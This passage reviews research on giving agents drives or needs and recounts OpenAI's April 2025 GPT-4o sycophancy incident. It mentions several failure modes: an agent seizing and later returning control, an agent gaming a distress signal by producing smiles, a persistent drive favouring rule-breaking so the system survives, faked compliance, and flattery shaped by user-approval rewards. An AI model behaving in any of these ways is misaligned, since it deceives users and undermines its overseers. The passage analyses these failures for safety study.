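He also describes a paperclip-making agent that scores each plan on how well it fits two explicit concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". The word "remain" matters because an agent that cared only about who ends up in control could take over and hand control back later. Enough paperclips could make up for some loss of human control if the agent takes a weighted average of the two scores, but not if it uses the lower score, as in Adalat and Belardinelli's "and".

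### Needs that depend on a partner

A designer who wants an agent to help others could instruct it to help or make the others' needs part of the agent's own drive. Yoshida and Man (2025) tested the second approach in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. Their simplest simulation has a "possessor", which has food, and a "partner", which can't reach any. Each has either high or low energy. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of falling to low at each step, and it stays low until the agent gets food. At each step the possessor either eats or passes food to the partner. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

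Yoshida and Man calculated each agent's drive from the probabilities in the battery example, 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low. They compared four versions of the possessor. The first responded only to its own energy. The second could also observe the partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. The third couldn't observe the partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive was added to its own, which they call affective empathy. The fourth had both kinds of empathy.

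The formula shows why the added drive makes a difference. This table gives the coupled drive after each choice, leaving aside the chance that an agent's energy falls in the same step:

| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | Drive before | Drive after eating | Drive after passing food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.08 |
| Low | High | 3.02 | 0.08 | 3.02 |
| Low | Low | 4.49 | 1.55 | 3.02 |

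The possessor gains most from feeding a hungry partner when the possessor isn't hungry, but it eats first when both are hungry. Without the coupling, passing food never reduces the possessor's drive, even if it can clearly see the partner's hunger.

The results matched this reasoning. Over 20 runs of each version, only possessors with coupled drives learned to keep both agents alive for long. Those that could see the partner's energy were more likely to pass food when it was low, while the others passed food often and indiscriminately. The same division appeared in a small grid, where the possessor had to carry food to the partner, and in an open field where both agents could move. In the field, an agent with very low energy couldn't move until the other fed it. In one recorded sequence, an agent fetched food and brought it to its stranded partner.

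Real agents can't read each other's energy directly, so Yoshida and Man gave the agents outward "expressions", each a list of five numbers generated from the agent's energy. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its expressions, then applied the same rule to its partner's expressions. In the grid, pairs lasted about 2,800 steps on average when the possessor could both see and share the need it had decoded, but only about 340 when it could see the need without sharing it. With sharing but an untrained decoder, the average was about 1,200.

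This is good evidence that, in these simulations, knowing about a need doesn't motivate an agent to meet it unless the need also affects its drive. It is weaker evidence about how to build helpful robots. The decoder worked because both agents produced expressions in exactly the same way, and a robot and a person don't. An agent that judges distress from expressions could also relieve its own drive by improving the expression, for example by getting a person to smile without fixing the underlying problem.

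### When a stated aim sets the drives

A designer may know the overall aim but not how the agent should weigh its needs along the way. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, let the agent learn the weights. They first trained a controller to act on any weighting of three objectives (energy, safety and achievement). They then froze it and trained a separate network to choose the weights in each situation, using only a reward for the overall aim of long-term survival.

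In simulated worlds designed by Liu, Tan and colleagues, the network learned to change its priorities as conditions changed, and the agent survived better than with any of the fixed or hand-written weights they tried. For example, the network might favour energy early on, then achievement once the agent could no longer recharge. A designer can therefore state one aim and let the network learn the trade-offs. But the weights can only select from behaviours the controller can already produce. Liu, Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best possible policy, which depends on how well the controller's repertoire covers that policy.

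### Persistent drives for language models

Language models usually start work when someone gives them a task and stop when it is done. Two proposals from 2026 would give them lasting drives, but neither includes a test of a language model with such drives.

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes a separate component that decides whether the system should continue, stop or change what it is doing, while a language model works out how. The paper's experiment tested only a much simpler idea, that useful behaviour can develop in a controller that can't reason and receives no reward. The controller, which had only twenty adjustable numbers in the versions that used sensors, steered a simulated body towards food. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller's lifetime ran out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over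 its body.

Shkolnikov ran three versions of this world, with 2,048 lineages in each of three repetitions. In the first, a rough guidance system brought the body close to the food. Selection favoured controllers that ignored the sensors and pushed constantly backwards, which held the body just inside the feeding area. Nobody had intended this, and a hand-built controller that used the sensors did better.

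In the second world, the guidance was out of date, so the push no longer worked. The controllers evolved to use their food sensors and spent 68 to 86 per cent of the time near food, compared with about 40 per cent for the best constant push. Shkolnikov then swapped the left and right sensor signals. Time near food fell below 1 per cent in populations that could no longer evolve, but recovered to above 40 per cent in all three repetitions with populations that kept evolving.

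This supports the claim that continued adaptation helps when a familiar cue changes its meaning. It provides little evidence about satisfaction signals, because the controllers had none. They couldn't sense how much of their lifetime remained, and all the adaptation came from selection among them. Shkolnikov acknowledges that survival acted as a fitness criterion for the population. Shkolnikov also warns that a lasting drive could come to favour breaking a rule if doing so helped the system persist, and proposes keeping permissions and hard constraints outside the part that adapts.

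*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) describes an agent with needs suited to conversation, such as competence, reducing uncertainty, caring for the user and staying within legitimate limits. The agent tries to keep each need within an acceptable range. In a ten-stage cycle, it estimates these needs, interprets the situation, chooses a type of action and evaluates the result. If a user arrives in distress, for example, the need to care rises, and the agent might express empathy and then guide the user through a breathing exercise, or it might choose to stay silent. It produces words only after choosing the type of action, so an overseer could trace a reply back to the needs behind it.

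The agent scores each possible action with this formula:

score = sum over goals of [weight × average support × (1 − objection₁) × (1 − objection₂) × …]

The average is a geometric mean, so support of 0.9 on one consideration and 0.4 on another gives 0.6. Mikeda and Goertzel want strong objections to act like a veto, especially on safety or legitimacy, but in the formula an objection cancels only the contribution of its own goal. If two goals each have a weight of 1, an action with support of 0.6 for care and a complete objection under legitimacy still scores 0.6. It beats a harmless action that scores 0.25 on each goal, or 0.5 in total. For a real veto, the designer would have to enter the objection under every goal or check it separately.

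Mikeda and Goertzel present the design as an architectural synthesis, not a complete implemented system. Their two example agents, a meditation companion and a research assistant, illustrate how the design should work but are not evidence that it works. They also recognise that a system might learn to fake compliance while pursuing something else, and recommend keeping records of its needs and actions that people can audit.

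### When users' approval outweighed a written standard

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. A new reward signal in training probably encouraged this behaviour, even though the company's *Model Spec* discouraged it.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new signal came from users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on ChatGPT's answers. It measured the users' satisfaction with an answer, not any need of the model's own.

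OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it agrees with the *Model Spec*, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the final behaviour. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With no weight on approval, training favours honesty. With equal weights, the honest answer averages 0.6 and the flattering one 0.7, so training favours flattery even though the older signals still score the honest answer higher.

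OpenAI gave a similar explanation in an early assessment. It believed that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal.

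The review before launch relied heavily on the same kind of evidence. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the deployment tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

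OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's written instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Changing the explicit instructions was faster, but OpenAI still had to replace the model because its training had gone wrong.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its review. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or poor personality, even when user tests look good. Under this commitment, a model that fails the written standard can be blocked despite users' approval, which was not the case in April.
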